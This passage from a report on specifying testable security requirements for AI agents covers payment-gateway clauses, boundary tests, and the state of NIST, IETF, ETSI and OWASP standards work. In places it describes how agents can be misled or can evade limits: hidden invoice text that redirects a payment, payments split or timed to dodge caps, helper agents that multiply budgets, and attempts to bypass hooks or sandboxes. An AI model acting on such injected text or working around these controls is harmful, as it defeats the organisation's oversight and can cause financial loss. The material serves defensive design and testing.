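| Part | What it settles | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
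| Agent covered | Which agent identities the limit applies to | A second agent does what the first may not |
| Action and resource | Which operation, on which records or accounts | "Access to finance" covers both reading an invoice and paying it |
| Numerical limit | The largest amount, count or duration | The tester has no boundary to test |
| Enforcement point | Which component outside the model allows or blocks the action | A developer writes the rule into the agent's instructions and stops there |
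| Behaviour on failure | What happens when a check cannot run | The payment goes through unchecked |
| Evidence | What record each decision leaves | An auditor cannot tell a refusal from a request that never arrived |
| Test | The steps and the expected result | Supplier and customer disagree about whether the system passed |

The first part needs particular care because some agents can create others, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note. Suppose a company limits its procurement agent to $20,000 a day, and the agent creates ten helpers. If the limit applies to each identity separately, the helpers can spend $200,000 a day. The requirement has to state whether the helpers share the original agent's limit.

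It is easy to forget to specify how a system behaves on failure, because that behaviour makes no difference while everything works. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. NIST's catalogue of security controls has entries for failure, named "Fail Secure" and "Fail in Known State", that are separate from ordinary access rules. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a common sentence template, has a dedicated pattern in which "if" something unwanted happens, "then" the system shall respond in a stated way. An author who fills in that pattern for each check has to decide what the system does when the check breaks.

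### MUST and SHOULD

A requirement also has to show how binding it is. Technical specifications usually use the definitions in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), which was written for the body that sets internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional.

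A tester can fail a system for a single violation of a MUST, but not for a departure from a SHOULD alone, because the operator may have had a good reason. An author can make a SHOULD testable by adding a requirement to record the reason for any departure. For example, operators SHOULD review the supplier register every week and MUST record the reason for each review they miss. The tester can then fail an operator who missed a review and recorded no reason.

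The Five Eyes agencies use "should" in its everyday sense and do not adopt Bradner's definitions. A company that copies their sentences into a contract therefore has to decide which ones its supplier may depart from.

Bradner also urged authors to explain the security consequences of ignoring each item, because most people who build from a specification lack the experience behind it. INCOSE advises keeping phrases about purpose out of the requirement sentence but allows more information alongside it. An author who followed both would write the rule without its reason and put the reason next to it.

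### Blanks for the organisation to fill

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a large catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies. Under its least privilege control, AC-6, organisations should allow users, or processes acting for them, only the authorised access they need "to accomplish assigned organizational tasks" (STIGViewer's online copy, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). The control contains no numbers or named resources, so an engineer would learn little more from it than from the Five Eyes sentence.

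Other controls contain explicit blanks. NIST's glossary describes an *assignment operation* as a parameter to which an organisation assigns its own value, such as a testing frequency or a list of roles to notify. *Final update to NIST CUI publications features ‘organization-defined parameters’* (Friedman, 2024) reports NIST's explanation that these parameters let agencies fit controls to their missions and manage risk. A blank has an advantage over a vague word like "regularly" because people can see when it hasn't been filled in.

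Filling one in can still leave much undecided. NIST (2026) outlined a version of the catalogue for predictive AI and planned a later volume on agents. The draft suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. An organisation that adopts this wording still has to define "significant" and pick the interval. For least privilege, the draft adds advice about separate identities and specific datasets but gives no values.

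A companion volume, SP 800-53A, sets out how to assess the controls. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapted its procedures for organisations outside government that handle sensitive federal information. Assessors have three methods:

- Examine: read or analyse policies, settings, logs and other material.
- Interview: discuss the safeguards with the people responsible for them.
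- Test: exercise a mechanism under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do.

Their example concerns accounts with administrator powers. The assessor first checks whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold such accounts, then whether it restricts the accounts to them, and third whether the holders use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. For a payment limit, the equivalent first check is whether the company has set a maximum. If it hasn't, the assessor finds a fault before anyone tests the software.

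Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information. A company that keeps no record of refused payments may therefore receive an "other than satisfied" finding even if its gateway works.

The method has a weakness when the organisation chooses its own values. A company could set its maximum payment at $5 million, enforce it flawlessly and pass both checks. Somebody has to judge the figure as well as its enforcement, and they need to know why the company chose it.

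### A payment requirement written out

The figures in this example are invented and are not recommendations from the Five Eyes agencies. The procurement agent's owners might replace its broad access with permission to pay only registered suppliers, only against approved orders, and at most $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per day. Its credentials would expire after 15 minutes, and payments would stop if the policy service, which checks each payment against the rules, were down.

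That decision is clear enough for a meeting, but an engineer needs more. Suppose the agent sends every payment request to a gateway, which consults the policy service and passes permitted payments to the payment system. The owners could then write:

1. The gateway MUST refuse each payment that lacks a matching approved order.
2. The gateway MUST refuse each payment to a bank account outside the supplier register.
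3. The gateway MUST refuse each payment above $5,000.
4. The gateway MUST refuse each payment that would take the agent's total for the day above $20,000.
5. The gateway MUST refuse each request that carries a credential more than 15 minutes old.
6. If the policy service fails to answer within two seconds, the gateway MUST refuse the payment.
7. The order system, the supplier register and the gateway's log MUST refuse each change that the agent requests.
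8. The payment system MUST refuse each instruction that the agent sends to it directly.
9. The gateway MUST log each request with its time, agent identity, order, account, amount and decision, and the clause behind any refusal.

Several terms need definitions. A matching approved order is one that purchasing staff have approved for that supplier, with at least the requested amount still unpaid. A day runs from midnight to midnight in the company's head office. "The agent" includes every agent it creates, so they all share one daily allowance. Clause 6 uses a two-second limit so that testers can measure whether a service is "down". Without a limit, it would be unclear whether a service that answers after a minute counts as down.

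The owners' original decision did not include clauses 7 and 8, but the other clauses depend on them. An agent that could approve its own orders or add its own suppliers could satisfy clauses 1 and 2 at will. In the Five Eyes scenario, the agent manages procurement approvals, so its owners would have to take away part of its job. Clause 8 prevents the agent from bypassing the gateway.

The owners should also be able to explain their figures. Suppose the company could survive a loss of $100,000, and its staff compare payments with bank statements at the end of every fifth day. With a limit of $20,000 a day, the agent could lose at most $100,000 between checks. If staff checked only every tenth day, the limit would need to be $10,000 a day.

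The credential's 15-minute expiry mainly prevents a thief who steals one from using it again the next day, provided that the thief cannot obtain a new credential. The thief could still request four payments of $5,000 within seconds and use up the whole day's allowance, though Clauses 1 and 2 would confine those payments to the company's own suppliers and orders. The expiry does not stop a hijacked agent, which can keep renewing its own credential.

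### Deriving the tests

Each clause now yields at least one request that should fail, and most also yield one that should succeed.

| Clause | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved order | $1,200 against an approved order with $1,200 unpaid | A second $1,200 against the same order; $1,200 against an order still awaiting approval |
| 2. Registered supplier | Payment to the supplier's registered account | The same supplier's name with a different account number |
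| 3. Single payment | $5,000.00 | $5,000.01 |
| 4. Daily total | A fourth $5,000 payment in one day | A fifth $5,000 payment that day |
| 5. Credential | A request with a credential 14 minutes 59 seconds old | The same request at 15 minutes 1 second |
| 6. Policy service | A valid payment while the service is running | The same payment after the tester stops or delays the service |
| 7. Protected records | None | The agent tries to approve an order, add a supplier or delete a log entry |
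| 8. Direct route | None | The agent sends a valid payment straight to the payment system |

For clause 9, the tester checks the log after every request in the table.

The successful requests matter because a gateway that refused everything would pass every test in the right-hand column. The amounts are close to the limits because programmers often make mistakes there. If someone wrote "less than $5,000" where the rule allows exactly $5,000, tests at $3,000 and $8,000 would miss the error.

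Each test request that is meant to fail should break only one rule. The payment of $5,000.01 needs an approved order for at least that amount, a registered supplier and a daily total well below the limit. Otherwise the gateway may refuse it for another reason, and a fault in clause 3 could go unnoticed. Testers can check the reason in the log, which records the clause behind each refusal.

Some faults appear only when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has already spent $15,000 of a $20,000 limit and two requests for $5,000 reach the gateway at once. If the gateway checks both before adding either to the total, each appears to fit within the limit, so both are approved and the agent spends $25,000. A tester should send the two requests simultaneously and confirm that only one succeeds.

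The tester can send most of these requests without running the AI model, because the rules apply no matter why the model makes a request. That makes the tests quick and repeatable. Measuring how often the model would attempt a forbidden payment is a separate test that takes many trials and some statistics.

### Payments that pass and still go wrong

Suppose a registered supplier sends a genuine invoice for $4,800 against an approved order but has not delivered the goods. The invoice contains hidden text instructing the agent to pay at once, and the agent does so. An attacker has redirected the agent without breaking any clause, because the gateway correctly finds nothing wrong with the order, account, amount or credential.

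Other problems can arise without an attacker. The agent might split an approved $9,000 order into two payments of $4,500, each within the $5,000 limit. This may be acceptable if the company set the limit to reduce the damage from a single mistake, but it defeats the purpose if the company wanted a person to look at large purchases. Clause 3 is worded the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need the recorded reason to know that the limit should apply to the order as well as the payment.

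The daily limit has a similar gap. Four payments of $5,000 just before midnight and four just after would total $40,000 within minutes. A limit over any 24-hour period would prevent this. The requirement also covers only payments. The attacker in the Five Eyes scenario altered contracts too, so the requirement would need separate clauses for contracts.

INCOSE distinguishes between checking that engineers built a system right and checking that they built the right system. The tests in the table do the first. The second requires the people who need the system to confirm that the requirements describe what they intended. ISO/IEC/IEEE include operational scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events, among the tools for this. For example, finance staff could work through a case where a supplier bills before delivering, then ask for a clause that requires a delivery record.

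Interviews can find problems that scenarios and software tests would miss. For instance, an assessor might learn that purchasing staff approve all the week's orders on Friday afternoon without opening them. Clause 1 would still pass its tests, although the approvals it relies on would provide very little oversight.

No list of clauses will capture everything the company means by a proper payment. The numerical limits are valuable partly because they cap the loss even when the gateway cannot detect that a payment serves the wrong purpose.

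### Do precise rules age too quickly?

One objection to such detail is that it goes out of date. Companies replace models, connect new tools and change suppliers. A limit that suited last year's purchases may block this year's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated allowlists may give agents access beyond their intended privileges. A former supplier still in the register would pass clause 2 indefinitely.

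Detail can also encourage people to collect the expected paperwork without asking whether the system is safe. Ross and Pillitteri list documents and mechanisms that assessors might look at for each requirement, but warn against treating the whole list as required evidence. An auditor of the procurement agent could file a screenshot of the $5,000 setting and never discover that the agent can reach the payment system directly.

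The usual advice is to specify the outcome and leave the method open. Bradner told authors not to use words like MUST to impose a particular method unless systems need it to work together, and INCOSE advises against specifying an implementation without a reason. Clause 3 follows this advice. If the company replaces the model, the gateway's supplier or the programming language behind the policy service, the system should still reject $5,000.01. If the company keeps its figures in a separate list, as NIST's blanks allow, it can also raise the limit without rewriting the rule or redesigning the test.

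The reply has limits. Naming a gateway outside the model is a choice of method, but INCOSE's exception covers it because there is good reason for it. The model can be deceived, and a rule that exists only in its instructions could fail along with it. A harder problem is that software can't check the outcome the company wants, which is to pay what it owes and nothing else. The clauses instead test substitutes for that outcome, and people may come to treat the substitutes as the goal.

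This part of the objection is stronger for tasks without natural units. An agent that answers complaints should treat customers fairly, but a gateway cannot measure fairness exactly. The company can still set exact limits on which records the agent may open and how much it may refund, and have people judge the quality of its answers.

For payments, the case for precise rules is stronger. A vague principle stays current largely because it contains nothing specific enough to become wrong, which also leaves a tester nothing to check. Precise rules can become outdated, and the better way to handle this is to review their figures on a fixed date and repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the gateway changes, which takes little effort when the tests run automatically.

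That review should concentrate on limits that are too loose, because users complain only about the tight ones. The reviewer has to check the log to find the loose ones. If the largest payment in six months was $1,900, the agent does not need permission to pay $5,000.

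## How far have governments and formal standards bodies got?

The payment clauses in the procurement example belong to one invented company. If every customer wrote its own clauses, a supplier would face a different test from each, and customers could not compare the results. A formal standard would give everyone the same clauses and tests. By December 2026, however, most official work on agent standards consisted of drafts, plans and informal advice, and the finished standards covered AI systems in general. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026) reported mid-year that several efforts were converging but nobody had yet ratified a single standard for agent identity.

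### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security. The initiative is a programme of work, so it contains no requirements that a tester could check.

A more specific proposal appeared the same month from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems out of commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. They were considering six:

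| Standard | What it does | Possible use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data | Lets an agent find and call tools in a consistent way |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues and delivers tokens that authorise access | Controls which services an agent may call |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on proof of identity and consent | Tells a service which user or agent it is dealing with |
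| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Distinguish one agent's process from another's |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes a retired agent's accounts everywhere |
| Next Generation Access Control | Represents access rules as a graph of users, resources and attributes | Changes an agent's permissions when circumstances change |

These standards serve different purposes, and a company might need several at once. For the agent that summarises invoices, SPIFFE could prove which program was calling, OAuth could supply the token for the mail service, and SCIM could close the agent's account when the company retired it. None of the three would establish whether a particular email belonged to this month's invoices.

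Booth and colleagues left that problem open. They asked readers how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how to link its identity to the person who must approve the action.

Booth and colleagues also asked how an organisation should rate the sensitivity of information that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it, and how it should decide whether the user may see the combined answer. Suppose an employee is allowed to see the office rota and the list of cancelled meetings. An agent that reads both might work out which colleagues are having medical treatment. A check on each file would find no violation, because each read was permitted.

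The proposed project would cover agents inside a company that do office work, analyse security data, or develop and deploy software. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, at least initially, because a company has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. It would also exclude systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. Companies already have to deal with some of the agents that the project would leave out.

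NIST lists the concept paper by Booth and colleagues as an initial public draft, with comments due by 2 April 2026. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses. Seven months after the deadline, the abstract of Galluzzo's November talk still described the demonstration project as planned.

The concept paper consists mainly of questions and possible topics, so a tester could not use it to fail a product. The finished project might not provide a much better basis for testing, because its main output would be a practice guide describing an example that NIST had built in its laboratory and the lessons learned. Engineers could copy the example, but a product would not be wrong just because it worked differently.

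NIST staff have also published advice on their cybersecurity blog. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. A company could copy a tenet into a contract and attach a test to it, but a supplier cannot claim formal conformance with a blog post, because it is not a NIST standard.

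### What a control overlay contains

The NIST project closest to producing checkable clauses is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards (called controls) with blanks that each organisation fills in. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, suggesting values for the blanks and explaining how each control applies. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST called the project COSAiS until October 2026, and older documents keep that name.

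NIST plans to publish its volume on agents last. In a January 2026 outline, it proposed starting with a general volume on method, followed by volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. It aimed to release drafts of the general and predictive volumes by the third quarter of the US fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December, the project page still offered the January outline for predictive AI and listed no published overlay for either kind of agent system.

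Predictive AI means systems that make predictions from data, such as when a machine will need maintenance or how well a job candidate will perform. The outline's entry for least privilege shows what an entry for agents may look like:

| Field | Entry for AC-06, Least Privilege |
|---|---|
| Already in the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI system's life | Continuous |
| Assumption | Access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation's wider identity management |
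| Changes to the control | Added discussion only |
| Related attacks | Two codes from NIST's classification of attacks on AI |

The moderate baseline is the set of controls NIST recommends for systems where a security failure would do serious harm. The overlay assumes the organisation already has this baseline in place and adds only the controls that AI requires. A company that adopted the overlay alone could miss much of the protection the overlay depends on. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was sound.

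The added discussion extends least privilege to services, models and data pipelines as well as people, and names AI agents as one kind of non-human identity. It also tells organisations to expect permissions to change during the system's life. But its advice on giving components their own identities begins "Organizations consider", so a company that considered separate identities and kept one shared account would have followed it. A tester could fail that company only if the sentence required separate identities.

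The whole sample has the same weakness. NIST proposed additional discussion for all eleven controls in the outline's summary table, but it proposed a value for only one blank, the schedule for vulnerability scans, and no changes to the mandatory text. The sample was incomplete and NIST wanted comments on the level of detail, so the final overlays may be stricter. If they follow this pattern, an assessor will still depend mostly on the limits each organisation sets for itself.

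An overlay for agents will also need different explanations for some of the same controls. The entry on preventing data from leaving a system, SC-07(10), covers attackers who extract information about a model or its training data. An agent might instead send out a customer's file through a tool it is allowed to use. NIST also listed other controls it might include, such as process isolation, system partitioning, fail-safe procedures and penetration testing. All four are relevant to agents, but the outline gives only their names.

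### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. A working group may then adopt the draft and revise it until its members broadly agree. After wider review and approval, the IETF publishes it as an RFC, though only some RFCs are standards.

*Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is at the start of the standards process. Three of its five authors work at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The authors posted version 02 as an individual draft on 21 October 2026, and no working group had adopted it. It will expire on 24 April 2027 unless they replace it, and it carries a standard notice that readers should cite it only as "work in progress". The authors want it to become an informational RFC, which would not be an internet standard.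 They wrote it to help IETF security experts decide which requirements deserve further work.

The title sounds more final than the contents, but the draft does describe how agents could obtain and use access in some detail:

1. The agent asks a credential authority for an identity. It offers proofs such as a signature made with its private key, evidence about the state of the machine it runs on, and an inventory of its models and datasets.
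2. The authority checks the proofs and issues a credential, which may name the agent's owner and capabilities.
3. A registry compares the credential with the agent's registration request. If the capabilities match exactly, it gives the agent a unique identifier.
4. When a person or another agent searches the registry, it returns only the records relevant to that requester and query.
5. A "master agent" receives requests from other organisations, checks their tokens and asks a policy service whether to allow each action.
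6. The master agent divides the job among other agents and gives each one narrower access than the original request carried.

The exact match in step 3 could become a good test. A tester could register an agent whose credential allows it to read invoices, then change the request to include payments, which the registry should refuse. Step 6 would need more detail, because the draft does not specify how much narrower the access must be. An agent that lost one unimportant permission would technically have less access than before.

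The choice of words creates a larger obstacle. Ni and colleagues adopt Bradner's definitions of MUST and SHOULD, but only where the words are in capitals. Apart from the paragraph that introduces these terms, the draft contains no capitalised MUST. The word "must" appears often in lower case, including in the rule that the registry must verify an agent's credential, but there it has only its everyday meaning. The capitalised SHOULDs are all in one short passage on secrets such as passwords and keys:

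- Agents SHOULD NOT have direct access to secrets.
- They SHOULD use the secret storage already built into their platform.
- They SHOULD obtain only temporary tokens or signed messages, through a trusted intermediary.

This is sensible protection against prompt injection, because an agent that never sees a password cannot reveal it. But a SHOULD allows exceptions, and the draft sets no maximum lifetime for a "temporary" token. So a tester could report that a product gives its agent a permanent password, but could not fail the product under the draft.

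The draft also needs to clarify whether a language model runs the master agent, which enforces policy, manages credentials and interprets incoming jobs. If one does, a stranger's message could influence how the limits are enforced, which would violate Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the monitor. The model would also be managing credentials, which conflicts with the advice to keep secrets away from agents. An engineer could avoid both problems by using conventional software to check tokens and hold credentials, and a model only to plan the work.

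Ni and colleagues say less about isolation. They place firewalls between organisations and suggest dividing a network into small segments, so that an attacker who takes over one agent cannot easily reach the rest. The policy service would change the rules at each segment's edge in response to error rates or unusual behaviour. A segment could be a group of network addresses or a single running program. The draft does not set a minimum, although protection would vary greatly between these options because agents in one large segment could still attack one another.

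Some related drafts are further along. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted two that Ni and colleagues rely on. One covers carrying identity and permissions from one organisation to another, and had reached version 17 by July 2026. The other covers transaction tokens, which keep the details of a request together as it passes between services, and had reached version 11. Both address parts of the agent problem, but neither would specify everything a safe agent product has to do.

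Ni and Liu have also written an individual draft on delegating permissions in batches. A coordinating agent would request several permissions at once and name the agent that should receive each. For a business trip, one agent might receive permission to read a calendar while another receives permission to buy a ticket, so neither would need both. The first version appeared only in July 2026.

### Finished standards for AI in general

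The European Telecommunications Standards Institute has already published a standard with mandatory language, ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must assess the risks and limit the system's permissions to those its function requires. Developers must also use dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege.

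A tester could fail a product against parts of this standard. An agent would violate the access rule if it had a payment permission that none of its functions used, or if its developer had never assessed its permissions. But the standard does not specify how much a payment agent may spend, or whether it needs access to all suppliers or just one. The rule on dedicated environments does more to protect model development than to restrict a running agent.

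ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern its use of AI. An auditor can refuse a certificate to a company that lacks them. A certificate would not show that a particular agent cannot reach the payroll system, for example, because the standard applies to the organisation and not to the product.

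The table gives the status of the main documents in December 2026.

| Document or project | Status | Could a tester fail a product against it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme under way | No, because it is not a specification |
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | Draft; comments closed in April | No, because it mainly asks questions |
| NIST's design tenets for agent identity | Blog post, October 2026 | Not formally |
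| NIST overlay for predictive AI | Outline for discussion | Only against limits the organisation has set |
| NIST overlays for agents | Planned | No, because none has been published |
| *Security Requirements for AI Agents* | Individual Internet-Draft | No, because it has no mandatory clauses |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published standard | Yes, in part, but it sets no numerical limits for agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard | No, because it applies to the organisation |

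### Why standards for agents are slow

Part of the delay comes from how agents pass authority to one another. Suppose a company's travel agent asks a hotel group's agent for a room, and the hotel's agent delegates the booking, payment and loyalty points to three other agents. The payment service at the end of the chain needs a record of who asked for the room, what that person permitted and which company vouched for the request. Ni and colleagues list the information that should survive each step, including the original requester's identity, the scope, the resource and the service for which the permission is valid. The two companies may also use different identifiers and login methods, which somebody has to translate without adding permissions.

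Even within one company, experts have not settled whose authority an agent carries. Ni and colleagues describe three possibilities and say the question needs more discussion:

- The agent inherits its owner's identity and access rights. This is easy to set up, but a finance director's agent could then do everything the director can, although its task may be only to read invoices.
- The agent has its own identity and rights. The company can keep these narrow, but it also has to prevent a junior employee from using the agent to reach records that the employee could not open directly. That would be Hardy's confused deputy again.
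- Agents need a completely new model of authorisation.

NIST favours a combination of the first two. Each agent would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Logs could then distinguish the agent from the person, which matters in finance and healthcare, where neither side should be able to deny a transaction later. A service could also check both sets of permissions and allow only actions permitted to both the agent and the person, which would stop the junior employee.

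NIST also argues that the methods people already use to delegate access to digital tools suit many uses of agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity systems, is less confident. It told NIST that the technology for detailed access control was "still maturing in its use and deployment", and identified a gap between what people and agents expect from that technology and what organisations have installed. Such a gap could exist even if the written standards were adequate, and a new standard would not close it if companies were slow to adopt that one too.

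*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes identifiers that do not depend on one central authority, signed digital statements about an agent, and methods of proving a fact without revealing the information behind it. The paper warns that a compromised agent in a financial system could set off a cascade of unauthorised transactions. That danger is real, but it does not by itself show that agents need a new form of identity, because the procurement company's payment gateway would limit the damage with ordinary credentials and a daily maximum. The case for new forms of identity is stronger when agents from unfamiliar organisations meet and have no shared authority to consult.

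The disagreement therefore arises partly because people have different settings in mind. Existing standards are a reasonable starting point for a company that controls its agents, its services and its staff accounts, and NIST limited its proposed project to that setting. They are less useful for the hotel booking, where several companies have to trust one another's claims. A single standard for both settings would take longer to agree on and might include features that the simpler setting does not need.

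Consensus procedures add to the delay. Standards bodies publish drafts, collect objections and revise the text, because companies are more likely to adopt rules they helped to write. NIST's concept paper received its hundreds of responses before the project had begun. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The committees missed the original deadline of April 2025.

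Some of this time is well spent. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes comments from two coalitions that want logs to separate what a person intended from what an agent carried out. That is easy to support in principle, but a standard would have to define how to record an intention that the user expressed in one vague sentence. If a committee chose a poor format now, suppliers might build it into thousands of products and resist changing it later. Delay also causes problems, because companies are already deploying agents and each has to invent its own limits in the meantime.

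A company that cannot wait can still use much of this work. It can apply the least privilege control from SP 800-53, fill in the resources, amounts and times itself, and have an assessor check them with NIST's published procedures. It can also turn the IETF draft's advice on secrets into mandatory clauses, such as one requiring the token service to refuse requests for tokens that last longer than 15 minutes. The contract should copy the wording in full instead of referring to the draft, because the text may change or the draft may expire in April.

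## What do the community specifications require?

Volunteers, security companies and software makers have moved faster than the formal standards bodies. Several of their documents already contain pass-or-fail product requirements that anyone can copy into a contract. The broadest set comes from OWASP. Its Top 10 lists describe what goes wrong with AI systems, but the detailed checks are in other documents.

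### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, or AISVS, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which run from training data to monitoring. Version 1.0 is the current stable release. Its text is now locked, and the project is preparing version 1.01 separately, so a contract that cites version 1.0 will keep its meaning. Each requirement begins with the words "Verify that" and belongs to one of three levels:

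- Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for production systems, and for those that handle personal data or deal with customers.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other likely targets of skilled attackers.

OWASP recommends at least Level 2 as the target for most production systems. A clause is therefore mandatory only for a product whose maker or buyer has chosen the clause's level.

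An April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows how the clauses work. Beard confirms in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the final chapter covers the same main topics, including execution budgets, human approval and tool isolation. However, the project renumbered and reworded clauses before release. For example, C9.4.3 was a clause on tamper-evident logs in the draft, but in version 1.0 it requires agents' credentials to rotate on a defined schedule. A buyer should therefore cite the version along with the number, as OWASP recommends.

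### Four clauses and their tests

The draft's first clause, at Level 1, covers execution budgets. The runtime, the software that runs the agent's loop, must limit each execution's elapsed time, spending and use of tokens (the units of text a model processes). It must also limit how many agents work at once and how many layers of subagents they can create. To test this, an engineer can replace the model with a script that always requests another step, set limits of 60 seconds and $2, and confirm that each limit stops the run by itself. A spending cap on the company's connection to the model provider does not satisfy the clause, so the engineer should switch off any such cap first.

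A Level 2 clause adds a running total for the whole chain of requests, so that helpers share a limit. Without it, if each agent may create five more and the runtime allows three layers of helpers, the original agent and its 155 helpers can spend $312 on separate $2 budgets. A tester would check this clause by keeping each agent below $2 while the group's total passes the limit for the chain.

The approval clause, also at Level 1, requires the runtime to block privileged or irreversible actions until a person explicitly approves them. The draft's examples include financial transfers, destructive deletions and external notifications. At Level 2, each approval must apply only to the exact details the person saw, work only once, and expire. A tester can approve sending a report to the company's auditor, change the recipient before the runtime acts, and confirm that the runtime refuses. The tester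 can then check that the runtime also refuses a used approval and an expired one. Without the Level 2 clauses, a product could get approval to send the report to one address and then send it to another.

Tool isolation requires each tool to run in its own sandbox with only the file, network and operating system access "appropriate to the tool's function". The tester can replace the tool with a small probe program that tries to open another tool's files, contact an unlisted address and exceed its memory quota. The first two attempts should fail, and the runtime should terminate the probe on the third. But "appropriate" is one of the vague adjectives that INCOSE tells authors to avoid, and a supplier and customer might disagree about whether a PDF converter needs the internet. A Level 2 clause settles this by requiring each tool to come with a declaration of its privileges. The runtime enforces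 the declaration, and the tester can compare it with the probe's results.

An AISVS Level 2 clause requires that passwords and other credentials stay out of everything the model can see, including the arguments of its tool calls. A tester can check this by issuing a credential that contains a unique marker, running varied tasks, recording all the text that enters and leaves the model, and searching it for the marker. The IETF draft only recommends something similar, as a SHOULD, but a product that claims AISVS Level 2 has to comply with the clause.

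These clauses are much easier to test than the Five Eyes advice, but like NIST's blanks, they let each organisation set the numbers. For example, an approval must expire within "a defined maximum" time, but an organisation could set that maximum at five years.

### Hooks, traces and an inventory

A rule about tool calls is of little use if the agent platform doesn't let outside software apply it. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to let outside software do so in the same way on every platform. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) reports that ACS was made public at version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. OWASP (2026) announced in September that ACS's contributors had donated the standard to OWASP's generative AI security project. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists three layers: Instrument, Trace and Inspect.

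The Instrument layer consists of hooks, which are points at which the platform pauses the agent and passes the details of its next step to other software. For example, before an agent sends an email, the platform would pass the recipient and attachment to a "Guardian Agent". This separate component applies the company's policy and tells the platform to permit, deny or modify the action. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* emphasises that policies should be portable, so a company could write a rule once and use it on several platforms.

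Tracing records each step the agent takes. Business Wire's launch announcement says the contributors are working on conventions for OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording what software does. With a shared format, an investigator could follow one task through products from different suppliers.

The Inspect layer is an inventory called an agent bill of materials, or AgBOM. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* says the inventory should let an auditor see which tools and models an agent contains, who wrote them, which versions are running and which outside services they use. It also has to change as the agent changes. This would help with the calendar agent that gains access to payments when somebody connects another tool. A tester could connect a tool during a task and check whether it appears in the inventory, but a pass-or-fail test would need a deadline, such as ten seconds.

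A platform could support every hook and still be unsafe if its owner writes a policy that allows everything. An agent that can run its own code might also send a file over the network without going through any hook, so a test of the hooks has to include attempts to bypass them.

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. It defines a portable file that specifies where, when and how a platform evaluates its policies. Buyers need to be careful with the abbreviation, because a contract that requires "ACS support" could mean either specification.

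### Checking an action against what came before

Some harmful actions look ordinary when considered separately. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but doing one after the other may leak the records. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that evaluates each action together with the session's history.

AARM represents an action as a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts). The terms are the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities involved, the session's context and the time. After action n, the system updates the context:

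Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

The new context contains everything in the old one, plus the latest action, its output and signals derived from them, such as whether the agent has now read personal data. The policy engine then evaluates the next action and the context together. It can allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or refer it to a person for a decision. The paper's abstract lists three special classes of action, and the body adds a fourth for uncertain cases.

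| Class | Usual rule | What the context indicates | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always refuse | Ignored | Deny | Deleting the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | A conflict with the user's request | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading customers' personal data |
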